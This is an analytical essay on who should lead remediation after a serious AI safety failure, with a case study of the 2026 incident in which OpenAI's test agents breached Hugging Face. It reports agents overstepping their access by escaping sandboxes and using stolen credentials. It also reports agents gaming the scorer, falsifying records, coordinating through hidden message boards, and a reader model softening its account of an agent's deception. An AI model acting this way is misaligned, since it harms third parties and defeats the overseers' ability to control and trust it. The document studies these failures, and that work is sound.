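# Should an AI developer lead its own remediation after a serious safety failure?

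## What has to be done after a serious AI safety failure, and who can be put in charge?

Remediation begins once someone notices a failure. It consists of stopping the damage, finding out why it happened, repairing the harm and its causes, and showing that the repair works. After a serious failure of an AI system, the developer that built it is the obvious choice to do this, because it owns the computers and employs the people who understand them. But the developer's conduct is also in question, and in other fields that has sometimes been reason enough to bring in someone else. Courts have put trustees in charge of bankrupt companies and receivers in charge of failing institutions, and prosecutors have required companies that broke the law to accept a monitor.

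The choice of who leads remediation matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It became a real one in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then led its own response.

### Some AI terms

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model behaves roughly as its developer wants. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

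An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and some freedom in using them. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, define agents as systems that "accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world". Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. A reasoning transcript combines the chain of thought with a log of what the agent did. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent whose chain of thought showed its plan to cheat on a test by skipping part of it.

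Developers use evaluations to measure what a model can do and how it behaves. They run the riskier evaluations in a sandbox, a computing environment that should have no open route to the company's other systems or to the internet. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the Hugging Face breach that it switches off certain safeguards during such tests so that the results show what the model can actually do. With those safeguards off, safety depends heavily on the sandbox.

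### What counts as a serious failure

There is no settled definition of a serious AI safety failure. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no consensus on the word "incident" and counts both harmful events and near misses. The OECD definition, which Ezell and colleagues use, requires actual harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers only cases where regaining control of an AI system is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude nearly everything that has happened so far.

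A workable middle definition is that a failure is serious when a developer's system did substantial harm, or nearly did, in a way that casts doubt on the developer's controls. At least three rather different events fit this definition.

- A model harms its users. A mild relative of this is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people and agree with them too readily.
- An agent escapes its test environment, as in the Hugging Face breach.
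- Someone steals a model by copying its weights, and can then run it without the developer's safeguards.

The theft belongs here because the same company has to explain how it happened and persuade others that it won't happen again, though Wei and Heim would class it as a security matter and leave it out. Theft also shows how much the available remedies vary. A developer can withdraw a bad update or shut down the machines an escaped agent is running on, but it can't shut down a thief's copy.

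### The work, task by task

The US standards agency NIST publishes a standard sequence for handling computer security incidents: preparation, detection, containment, removal of the threat, recovery and a review afterwards. AI failures require some additional steps, mainly because the model itself may be faulty. The full list has eight tasks: contain the failure, preserve the evidence, notify and compensate those harmed, find the root cause, repair the model and its safeguards, reform the organisation, verify the repair, and decide whether to restart the system. In practice these tasks overlap, and some interfere with others.

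Containment can't wait for an outsider to arrive. For a compromised agent, the checklist in *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, starts with revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing network traffic and freezing its queued work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds steps that only the model's provider can take, such as isolating the servers that run the model, suspending further training and returning to a checkpoint known to be safe. All of this takes people who already know the system. In the first hours of its response, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and a newcomer probably couldn't have told those from the genuine ones so quickly.

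Containment can conflict with preserving evidence. Wiping a compromised machine helps contain the failure but destroys evidence unless someone has copied the disk first. *SoK* recommends keeping tamper-evident logs, conversation histories and snapshots of the agent's memory. Ezell and colleagues want developers to retain activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give these to investigators on request. Here too, the developer has to preserve the evidence because nobody else has the files, but an outsider who comes later may be unable to tell what is missing.

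Another weakness of evidence from AI agents is that the agents may have doctored it. After the Hugging Face breach, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and from the safety group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that agents had successfully faked parts of the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated, though only on a small scale.

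Notifying those affected requires the developer's inside knowledge at first, because its logs may be the only record of whose systems an agent entered. But a company that owes compensation shouldn't set the amount. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) quotes Senator Josh Hawley as saying at a September 2026 hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it". The lawsuit an advocacy group had filed over the breach the day before sought a court order rather than damages. The order would bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, which would place a small degree of outside control on the company's future conduct. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

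Finding the root cause means identifying the technical and organisational conditions behind the immediate trigger. Ezell and colleagues borrow from the study of human error in aviation and look for causes at three levels: how the developer built and trained the system, the circumstances in which it was working, and the mistakes the agent made in perceiving, deciding or acting. Suppose an agent reads a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer didn't filter the agent's inputs well enough, and whoever deployed the agent let it visit such pages. Both are causes, but the developer ought to fix the first and the deployer the second, so an investigator with a stake in the answer has some room to favour the one that is cheaper to fix.

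The developer may also not know what caused the failure. When GPT-4o turned sycophantic, OpenAI could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined badly. On July 28, 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such behaviour. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A deeper inquiry might retrain a model without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. Of the eight tasks, finding the cause most needs both inside knowledge and independence, which makes it the hardest to assign.

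Repairs can change the model or the systems around it. Tightening network rules, improving monitoring and narrowing permissions are relatively quick. Changing the model means retraining it or returning to an earlier checkpoint, and retraining can seem to have worked when it hasn't. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the bad behaviour. A developer that penalised such reasoning in good faith would see cleaner transcripts and might well conclude that it had fixed the problem.

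The organisation usually needs repair as well. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures, controls and norms as on the model. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, for example, an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents misusing an internal server, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Only managers can change how a company handles such a warning, but they also set up the old way of handling it.

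The case for an outsider is strongest in verification. *SoK* recommends turning each incident into a permanent test, so that the same failure can't return unnoticed. These tests are sensible, but a developer can pass them all by fixing only the failures it has already seen. Somebody also has to check whether the remedy addresses the cause, and the people who designed it are badly placed to do so.

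The last step is restart. Gruetzemacher says the threat must be removed before containment is relaxed, because otherwise the original danger returns. Something like this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after taking a compromised server offline, and agents reached the public internet by a new route the following day. The developer can supply much of the technical advice needed to decide when to restart. But it bears the losses from each day of delay, while other people may be harmed if it restarts too soon, so there is good reason for someone else to have a say.

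### Investigating, overseeing and controlling

Being "in charge" of this work can mean at least three things. An investigator obtains evidence and reports what happened. An overseer follows the work, checks it against some standard and reports to a person who can act. A controller gives the orders, such as to shut down a system, spend money or dismiss the head of research. One person can hold all three powers, but they can also be divided. US bankruptcy law, for instance, provides for an examiner, who investigates misconduct but doesn't run the company, and a trustee, who replaces the management.

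One reason to separate the power to investigate from the power to punish is that people are less willing to report their mistakes to an office that can fine them. An engineer would probably also be less open with an investigator who could fire her. Wei and Heim, who reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries, note that systems for learning from accidents and systems for holding people to account tend to need opposite designs.

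The smallest change from a developer working alone is for it to hire advisers. OpenAI brought in outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike after the breach. Advisers add skill and perhaps some candour, but they work for the company, which decides what to ask them and what to do with their answers.

An outside assessor is more independent than the developer, but one who comes by invitation has to consider future invitations. Wijk and colleagues took no fee from OpenAI, though they accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They spent six days on its premises. OpenAI set the range of dates they would study and could redact non-public information, and its planned remediation was outside their scope. They disclosed that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this had affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction,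 though they stand by their conclusions.

The terms given to outside assessors vary and are changing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based on a single internal document. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. That same month, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported much broader access. Apollo Research wants access of this kind to become normal. It would make investigations far better, but it wouldn't give assessors the authority to give orders.

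Unlike an assessor, a monitor has the backing of a court, prosecutor or regulator. The company's managers stay in charge, but they have made promises to that authority, and the monitor reports on whether they are keeping them. A receiver or trustee takes control from the managers. Direct government control could go further, or it could be quite narrow. Gruetzemacher lists emergency shutdowns by regulators among possible responses to an accidental loss of control, and officials can order a shutdown without knowing how to repair a model.

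| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Who sees the evidence | Who can give orders | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | The developer | The developer | The developer's managers | The developer |
| Developer with hired advisers | The developer, by contract | The advisers, as far as the developer allows | The developer's managers | The developer |
| Outside assessor | The developer and the assessor, by agreement | The assessor, within the agreed access; the public, after any redactions | The developer's managers | The agreement, for the assessment; the developer, for the repairs |
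| Monitor | An authority, often in a settlement with the company | The monitor, and the authority through the monitor's reports | The company's managers, under threat of penalties from the authority | The authority, or a date in the settlement |
| Receiver | The court that makes the appointment | The receiver, and the court through the receiver's reports | The receiver, within the court's order | The court |
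| Trustee | Bankruptcy law and the court | The trustee, and the court and creditors through filings | The trustee, with the court's approval for major steps | The court |
| Direct government control | The government, within its legal powers | Officials | Officials | The government, subject to the courts |

The rows are pure types, and a real arrangement could mix them task by task. A developer might contain the failure and repair the model while independent researchers looked for the cause and a regulator held a veto over restart. To run the repair itself, the regulator would have to know what to do next. Holding a veto would be much less demanding, because the regulator would only have to judge whether the evidence for the repair was good enough, and could require the developer to produce more.

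## Why might the developer be the best party to lead, or the worst?

The developer may be the best party to lead because it knows its own systems and can act quickly. Much of what its engineers know is not written down, and an outsider would first have to hire people, get access and learn how everything fits together. Few people outside the company could do the work, and many of them work for its competitors.

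Another argument for letting the developer lead is that it pays for the repair, so it has some reason not to spend money on measures that achieve nothing. If it also designed the repair, it can't blame anyone else when the repair fails. An outsider with no stake in the company may be too cautious, because everybody will know who approved a restart if the system fails again, but hardly anyone will notice a month of needless delay.

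But the developer also has the most to lose from an accurate account of the failure. Plaintiffs can quote its findings in court, and customers can read them. Competitors gain ground every week the system stays off. The developer controls the logs that would show what happened, and the executives who approve the final report may be judging their own decisions.

A developer could leave an underlying cause out of an internal report without writing anything false. Suppose an agent escapes through a badly configured server during a test that managers had scheduled too tightly for anyone to check the servers. An engineer can fix the server in an afternoon, but changing the schedule would delay the next model, and somebody would have to tell the boss that the schedule was the problem. The developer might therefore report only the server fault.

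### A small model

Economists study a general version of this problem, in which a decision-maker can delegate to someone who knows more but wants something slightly different. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, shows that delegating is better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

A much simpler model illustrates the trade-off for remediation. Possible repairs lie on a scale from 0, changing nothing, to 1, scrapping the system. One point on the scale is the best repair, and the loss from any other repair is its squared distance from that point, so a repair twice as far away is four times as bad.

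- The developer knows the best point but aims a distance b away from it, for a loss of b². If the best repair is 0.7 and b is 0.2, the developer settles for 0.5 and the loss is 0.04.
- An outsider who takes over has no such bias but doesn't know the best point. Its guesses are right on average, with an error variance of v, so its expected loss is v.
- A monitor leaves the developer in charge and halves its bias, at a cost of c. The loss is b²/4 + c.

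With v = 0.03 and c = 0.01, the losses are as follows.

| Developer's bias (b) | Developer leads | Developer leads under a monitor | Outsider leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0125 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0325 | 0.03 |

With these values, the developer should lead alone when its bias, b, is below about 0.115, a monitor is best when b is between about 0.115 and 0.283, and the outsider should take over when b is higher. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured the bias of an AI developer, and whether real monitors would halve it is an empirical question. More generally, a monitor is worth having at some level of bias only if c is less than three-quarters of v. If outsiders knew nearly as much as the developer, v would be tiny, and an authority could replace a biased developer instead of monitoring it.

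In practice the authority won't know b. Suppose it thinks b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. The expected loss is then 0.05 if the developer leads alone, 0.0225 if it leads under a monitor, and 0.03 if an outsider leads. The monitor has the lowest expected loss, even though it would be the wrong choice if the authority knew b to be either value. In this example, uncertainty about the developer's bias is a reason to appoint a monitor.

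The model also leaves out the harm caused by delay. At b = 0.3 the outsider does better than the monitor by only 0.0025, so the monitor would be the better choice there too if the weeks spent learning the system did more harm than that. During containment, when an agent may still be loose, the harm from delay would probably outweigh everything else.

### Why the outsider can't simply ask

If the outsider decides after hearing the developer's advice, some of what the developer knows is lost. The outsider has to discount advice from a party with a known bias, which gives the developer a reason to slant its advice further to offset the discount. According to Foerster and Habermacher, the reason to delegate in Dessein's model is to avoid this loss of information.

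The loss can be large even when the bias is small. Suppose b is 0.1, so the developer always wants a repair 0.1 smaller than the best one, and the best repair is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the outsider added 0.1 to the developer's figure, the developer would start reporting figures another 0.1 lower, and precise figures would soon be useless. The developer can credibly convey only whether the best repair is below or above 0.7. The outsider then picks the middle of that range, which is 0.35 or 0.85. When the best repair is exactly 0.7, the developer would like 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by lying. The average loss is about 0.031, three times the loss from letting the developer decide.

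This applies to claims that the outsider can't check. An outsider who can read the logs and rerun the model doesn't have to take anyone's word for what they show. Better access therefore lowers v directly and strengthens the case for putting an outsider in charge.

Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme, which weakens the case for giving a regulator a veto over restart. A developer facing a veto would presumably tailor its proposal to what the regulator would accept, and some of what it knows would go unused. But deciding on restart is easier for a regulator than designing a repair, so the finding is probably a better argument against letting the regulator veto individual parts of the repair.

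In a model that Szalay (2024) co-wrote, a greater chance of extreme situations makes asking for advice worse relative to delegating, while an ordinary increase in variance makes both worse without changing which is better. The first result may not support delegating to the developer after an AI failure, because the decision-maker in the model pays for adapting to the situation, whereas the developer pays for much of the repair. The developer's reluctance therefore probably grows with the size of the repair needed. If so, assuming a constant bias b understates the developer's bias in the cases that matter most.

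### Authority on paper

An outsider can also be in charge without deciding much. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A superior who knows too little to improve on a subordinate's proposal will approve it for fear of picking something worse. A court could give a receiver every legal power over an AI developer, and the developer's engineers might still make most of the decisions.

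Urgency and overload make a regulator more likely to simply accept the developer's repair. Aghion and Tirole give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when it arrives. A regulator who first hears about a repair from the final report is in much the same position.

Close oversight can also give a subordinate less reason to investigate. In the Aghion and Tirole model, the superior and the subordinate both put effort into finding out which project is best. If the superior finds out, she imposes her own preference and the subordinate's work is wasted. If she finds out 40% of the time, for example, his findings matter in only the other 60% of cases, so he has less reason to look. Giving him the decision makes him look harder, but he will sometimes choose a project that she wouldn't have.

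Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases where everyone knows in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or tax fraud, and more checking simply improves behaviour. Remediation involves both kinds of work. Keeping the logs is a known duty, and an outsider can enforce it without discouraging anyone. Finding an unexpected cause takes initiative, and engineers who expect a receiver to overrule them may not search as hard, though professional curiosity might partly make up for that.

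They may also withhold information. When interests diverge enough, a subordinate in this model does better by withholding information that would help the superior investigate, since she might use it to overrule him. An agent who makes the decision himself has no such reason to withhold it. Putting an outsider in charge of an unwilling developer can therefore make the outsider worse informed, so v isn't really fixed. Legal powers to demand records help only when somebody knows which records to ask for.

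One compromise is to let the subordinate act and take the decision back only when letting it stand would do more damage than intervening. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation. Both the subordinate's initiative and the superior's loss of control then fall between their levels under full delegation and under no delegation. Here, the developer would lead remediation under the threat of a takeover. The threat gives the developer a reason to do the repair properly, but also a reason to hide anything that might trigger the takeover. The incentive to hide problems exists well before any failure, when the company is deciding how closely to watch its own systems.

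### The cost of finding out

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines when the threat of liability makes a company less willing to investigate itself. It starts with strict liability, under which a company pays for its employees' wrongdoing no matter how careful it was. Monitoring employees deters some violations, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest.

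In their example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor them, and the authorities detect each violation with a probability of 1/5. If the fine for each violation is F, the company expects to pay F in total. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the chance of detection rises to 1/2, so the company expects to pay 1.5F plus the cost of monitoring, and is better off not monitoring. Raising the fine doesn't help, because the expected fines rise by the same proportion with or without monitoring.

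Arlen and Kraakman would therefore set high penalties and reduce them for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all three would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $10 million of harm and has a 50% chance of being detected, that company's fine would be $20 million. Letting careful companies off entirely would encourage too much of the risky activity, because they would no longer pay for all the harm it causes.

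AI developers face a similar problem if every additional escape they find in their logs could bring a lawsuit or a takeover. The parallel isn't exact, because Arlen and Kraakman write mainly about deliberate wrongdoing by people, who behave better when they fear discovery. Monitoring may do much less to deter an AI agent, but it can still prevent harm if the developer catches the agent in time to stop it.

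A developer also has a stronger incentive to avoid investigating some things than others. Once an incident is public, the developer can't escape liability for it just by declining to investigate. But it can avoid discovering other incidents, or learning that its managers had received a warning. Its bias may therefore show up more in which dates, systems and decisions the investigation covers than in what it says about the known failure.

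Hiring outsiders only partly solves this. Arlen and Kraakman point out that insiders often investigate better because they know more, and that companies tend to withhold information from the outsiders they hire. A company can also reach a private understanding with its investigators that they will go easy on it. In the small model, a hired investigator could have both the outsider's error and the developer's bias, for a loss of b² + v. At b = 0.2 that is 0.07, a higher loss than any of the three arrangements in the table.

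### When it makes sense to impose reforms

Rewarding companies for investigating themselves works only if the people running them act in the company's interest. *Corporate Governance Regulation through Nonprosecution* (Arlen and Kahan, 2017) examines what to do when they don't. It covers agreements in which US prosecutors stop seeking a conviction in return for changes at the company, such as a new compliance programme, additional directors or a monitor. Justice Department policy at the time favoured such changes for any offending company whose compliance programme had been deficient.

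Arlen and Kahan think this is much too broad. Rules announced in advance apply to every company, including those that haven't been caught, and regulators generally know more than prosecutors about which safeguards work. If managers run a company in its shareholders' interests, a large enough fine for weak safeguards will get them to strengthen the safeguards, so prosecutors don't need to redesign the company.

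The exception is a company whose managers gain personally from weak policing even though the company loses. Arlen and Kahan give the example of executives who will soon retire, whose bonuses depend on this year's and next year's revenue, and whose company is expanding into a region where bribes win contracts. Weak policing raises sales now, and any fines will arrive after the executives have left, so a penalty on the company hardly affects them. It then makes sense to hold these managers to specific duties, or to move oversight to outside directors or a monitor. Making managers personally liable is more direct, but it is often hard to tell which manager was responsible, and managers who fear liability may overspend the company's money to protect themselves.

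A company is less likely to have this problem, or to still have it, if a controlling shareholder can discipline the managers, if the managers promptly reported the wrongdoing and cooperated, or if the owners or management have changed. For example, Arlen and Kahan doubt that prosecutors had good grounds for the reforms they required after an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine. By then, another company had bought Massey, and Massey's chief executive had left.

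Being in a race doesn't by itself establish that an AI developer meets the condition. If being first is worth a great deal, shareholders may want to hurry just as much as managers do, and the people who lose from weak safeguards are mostly outside the company. On Arlen and Kahan's reasoning, the answer is then to make the company pay for the harm it causes, or to set rules for all developers in advance. General rules have another advantage in a race because they bind every competitor they cover. A monitor at one company slows only that company, and might let a less careful one take the lead.

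Fines have a limit, though, because a serious AI failure could do more damage than the developer could pay for. For such companies, Arlen and Kahan recommend regulation in advance, with penalties for missing safeguards even if no one has been harmed. Suppose adequate safeguards cost $10 million, and the company is fined only if a disaster happens and the authorities trace it to the company. If the chance of that is 1%, the fine has to be at least $1 billion to make the safeguards worth buying. If inspectors would catch missing safeguards half the time, a $20 million fine is enough.

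Some developers may still meet the condition. Their executives might hold share options that pay off with a launch, or care more than the shareholders do about being first. An executive who thinks the next two years will decide the race may care as little about a fine in year five as the retiring executives did, although a shareholder with the same belief would feel the same way. The exception for controlling shareholders also looks weak here, because it depends on them wanting profit. A founder who controls the votes and wants above all to win might accept the fines to do so.

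Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the company paid its executives, who overruled the safety staff and what the board knew. Arlen and Kahan think prosecutors are well placed to learn this because they are already investigating the crime. If the developer investigates itself, the authority may never get the information it needs to decide whether the developer should lead. This is a reason to have an outsider investigate early, even if the developer keeps control of the repairs.

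Arlen and Kahan also ask a narrower question than the one raised by an AI failure. They ask how to deter the next crime, and rules set in advance are usually better for that. They acknowledge that governments may fail to set good rules because of industry influence, political gridlock or lack of time. If an authority has no such rules and a developer is about to restart a system it may not have fixed, the authority can't deal with the immediate danger by legislating for the whole industry. It may need to impose conditions on that one company, even if the company's managers have been entirely loyal to their shareholders.

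## What happened when OpenAI led its own remediation in 2026?

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided what to investigate, which outsiders to let in, what to repair and when to restart. Most of the evidence about how this went comes from OpenAI. Three outside researchers examined part of it, and three former employees dispute the company's account of why it dismissed them.

### The warnings and the breach

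In May 2026 OpenAI accidentally gave some agents impossible tasks during training. One agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal server asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, using the server as a message board. By May 26 agents had also accessed the internet without permission. At about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the internet access. Some agents used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed, though OpenAI says it has no evidence linking this to the later breach.

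In late June, agents gained administrator control of the server. This caused the June 27 alert, after which on-call staff let the test continue. The server stopped working on July 4. OpenAI took it offline, preserved its contents, rebuilt it and closed the routes the agents had used, then resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or its significance at that point.

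The argument for letting a developer lead relies heavily on what its staff know. Here, one team had seen the message board in May and the responders had seen it in June, but the people in charge in July either hadn't heard about it or hadn't understood it. An outsider who had read both teams' notes might have understood the situation better than anyone at the company.

The July repair also dealt only with the server. The research model that later did most of the damage had been trained while the old message board was running, and on July 8 its agents built a new one. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the new board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to 13.

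Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 an alert led OpenAI to agents attacking its own systems, and on July 20 responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files those agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise that its own agents were responsible, and it needed Hugging Face's records to make the connection. It told the public on July 21.

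### Containment and OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI moved quickly once it knew of the problem. On July 20 it blocked the test from running anywhere in the company, cut the research environment's outgoing network traffic and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved. On July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On July 29 it shut down another checkpoint from the same family that the earlier count had missed. The company evidently had no complete list of what it was running, though an outsider is unlikely to have found the checkpoint sooner.

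CrowdStrike's job was to assist OpenAI's outside lawyers, validate key findings and suggest changes. US companies often hire investigators through their lawyers because legal privilege may then keep the findings out of court, though that may not have been the reason here. Whatever the reason, an adviser in this position is much better placed to catch a client's mistakes than to tell whether the client is being candid.

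To find out why the agents behaved as they did, OpenAI searched millions of past training and evaluation runs for similar behaviour. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that produced the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. It broke into where the original was stored and copied it, and the training system rewarded it for the answer. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same throughout one training run, but the more serious kind, such as messages passing on data that other agents shouldn't have had, rose sharply.

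Outsiders would have struggled to produce these findings, which required access to the training records and an understanding of how the rewards worked. The findings are also unflattering to OpenAI, since they mean its own training had encouraged the behaviour. The company may have protected itself in other ways, but it didn't do so by hiding technical causes.

OpenAI was less forthcoming about its decisions. In its August 26 technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it records the on-call advice of June 27 without explaining the reasoning behind it. The report concentrates on technical lessons, much like the hypothetical report that covers the badly configured server and omits the rushed test schedule, although OpenAI says it is separately reviewing how it handles such incidents.

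OpenAI also describes the breach as an outlier caused by an unlikely combination of circumstances. Its own evidence supports this only in part. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198, so the impossible tasks clearly mattered. But OpenAI traces the agents' habits to its ordinary training, where some tasks were also impossible by accident. It adds that the instructions and software used in its commercial products can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. However, the agents were running without those protections when they attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI will presumably go on testing research models without some of them.

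The plan of action has four parts.

- **Containment.** OpenAI would cut high-risk research work off from the internet and put several independent barriers around it.
- **Monitoring.** Automated monitors would read agents' chains of thought during training and evaluation, and aim to alert staff within 30 minutes of seeing something worrying. If the staff couldn't rule out a real problem in another 30 minutes, OpenAI would expect them to pause the work.
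- **Training.** OpenAI would discourage unsafe behaviour and cheating more consistently, and set thresholds for intervening while a model is still in training.
- **Incident response.** The company would settle in advance who can stop work, isolate systems and approve a restart.

OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could test that claim against its records, but the outside researchers had no mandate to check it. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's nonprofit arm, both reviewed the remediation. The committee is more independent than the managers but is still part of OpenAI's governance.

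### Three outsiders for six days

METR and Redwood Research conducted a small outside inquiry. Two people from METR and one from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. METR charged no fee but received free use of OpenAI's models.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they concealed it or worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed. The agreement left out three matters that METR had included in its proposal for such investigations, published one day earlier: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards,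 investigation and planned repairs.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. This excluded the warnings in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems, which went on until July 19. The researchers also studied a copy of the message board made on July 20, after agents had gained enough control to alter the board. They thought tampering unlikely, but couldn't check without transcripts from after July 13.

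The first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the researchers noted in an interim report that the set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader one, bringing the total to about 1,300. On the third visit, with the larger set, the researchers learned that a term they had taken for a project stage was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. They had no power to demand the extra data, but they could have published a report with a large gap in it, which would have embarrassed OpenAI too.

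They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could ask for data, but they couldn't search the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had locked it away to contain it, which made the cause harder to find. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. It was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, though it accounted for only about 5% of the activity. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Another copy of the model, asked to look again, suggested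 that the first had perhaps been too severe, partly because the other agents had approved the change. The researchers noticed these problems, but say they may have missed others and can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

Despite these limits, the inquiry produced an account of the agents' motives that differs from OpenAI's. OpenAI presents the attack on Hugging Face mainly as an attempt to find the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. Many already had a way to generate the answers but mistakenly believed the scorer would check how they had got them. The distinction matters for repairing the model because hiding the answers more securely wouldn't stop agents from attacking the scorer.

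The two reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw to falsify records affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on, but the outsiders found small successful falsifications in about 7% of their transcripts. Both could be right if the falsified records weren't the logs that the graders and monitors use. But the outsiders hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job, so readers can't tell whether this explains the difference.

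OpenAI used its right to redact and limited the outsiders to thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Their private version had more than a hundred. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. These terms gave them somewhat more freedom than METR (2026) had in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish.

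METR defends the arrangement on practical grounds. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies. If a company regrets inviting investigators in, it may not do so again, and its rivals may not either. The researchers praise OpenAI for answering questions during a busy period and for sharing more data when they asked, and Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an "excellent precedent". Their defence is reasonable, because if they had insisted on examining OpenAI's repairs, there might have been no outside inquiry, and the account of the agents' motives would then have gone uncorrected.

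But the same argument applies to every future invitation. Each time, a company that can refuse entry has more bargaining power than the investigators, and its advantage grows the more they value the next invitation. METR was admirably frank in disclosing that this concern affected some of its drafting, but readers can't tell which passages it changed.

Critics of OpenAI have been most concerned about decisions the inquiry did not cover. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, says these include how closely to supervise an untested model, what to do when agents were found coordinating to escape, and how soon to resume work after a partial repair. It says that state attorneys general had already obtained commitments from OpenAI about such decisions, and that the nonprofit must answer for them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, complains more broadly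 that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The inquiry is a partial exception because outsiders wrote the text, though OpenAI chose which subjects they could cover.

### Two pauses and another escape

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for tightening safeguards: the Hugging Face breach, and early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that company policy classes as critical. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the policy committed OpenAI to pausing at this level. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct response to Hugging Face, so it is unclear how much of the pause counts as remediation.

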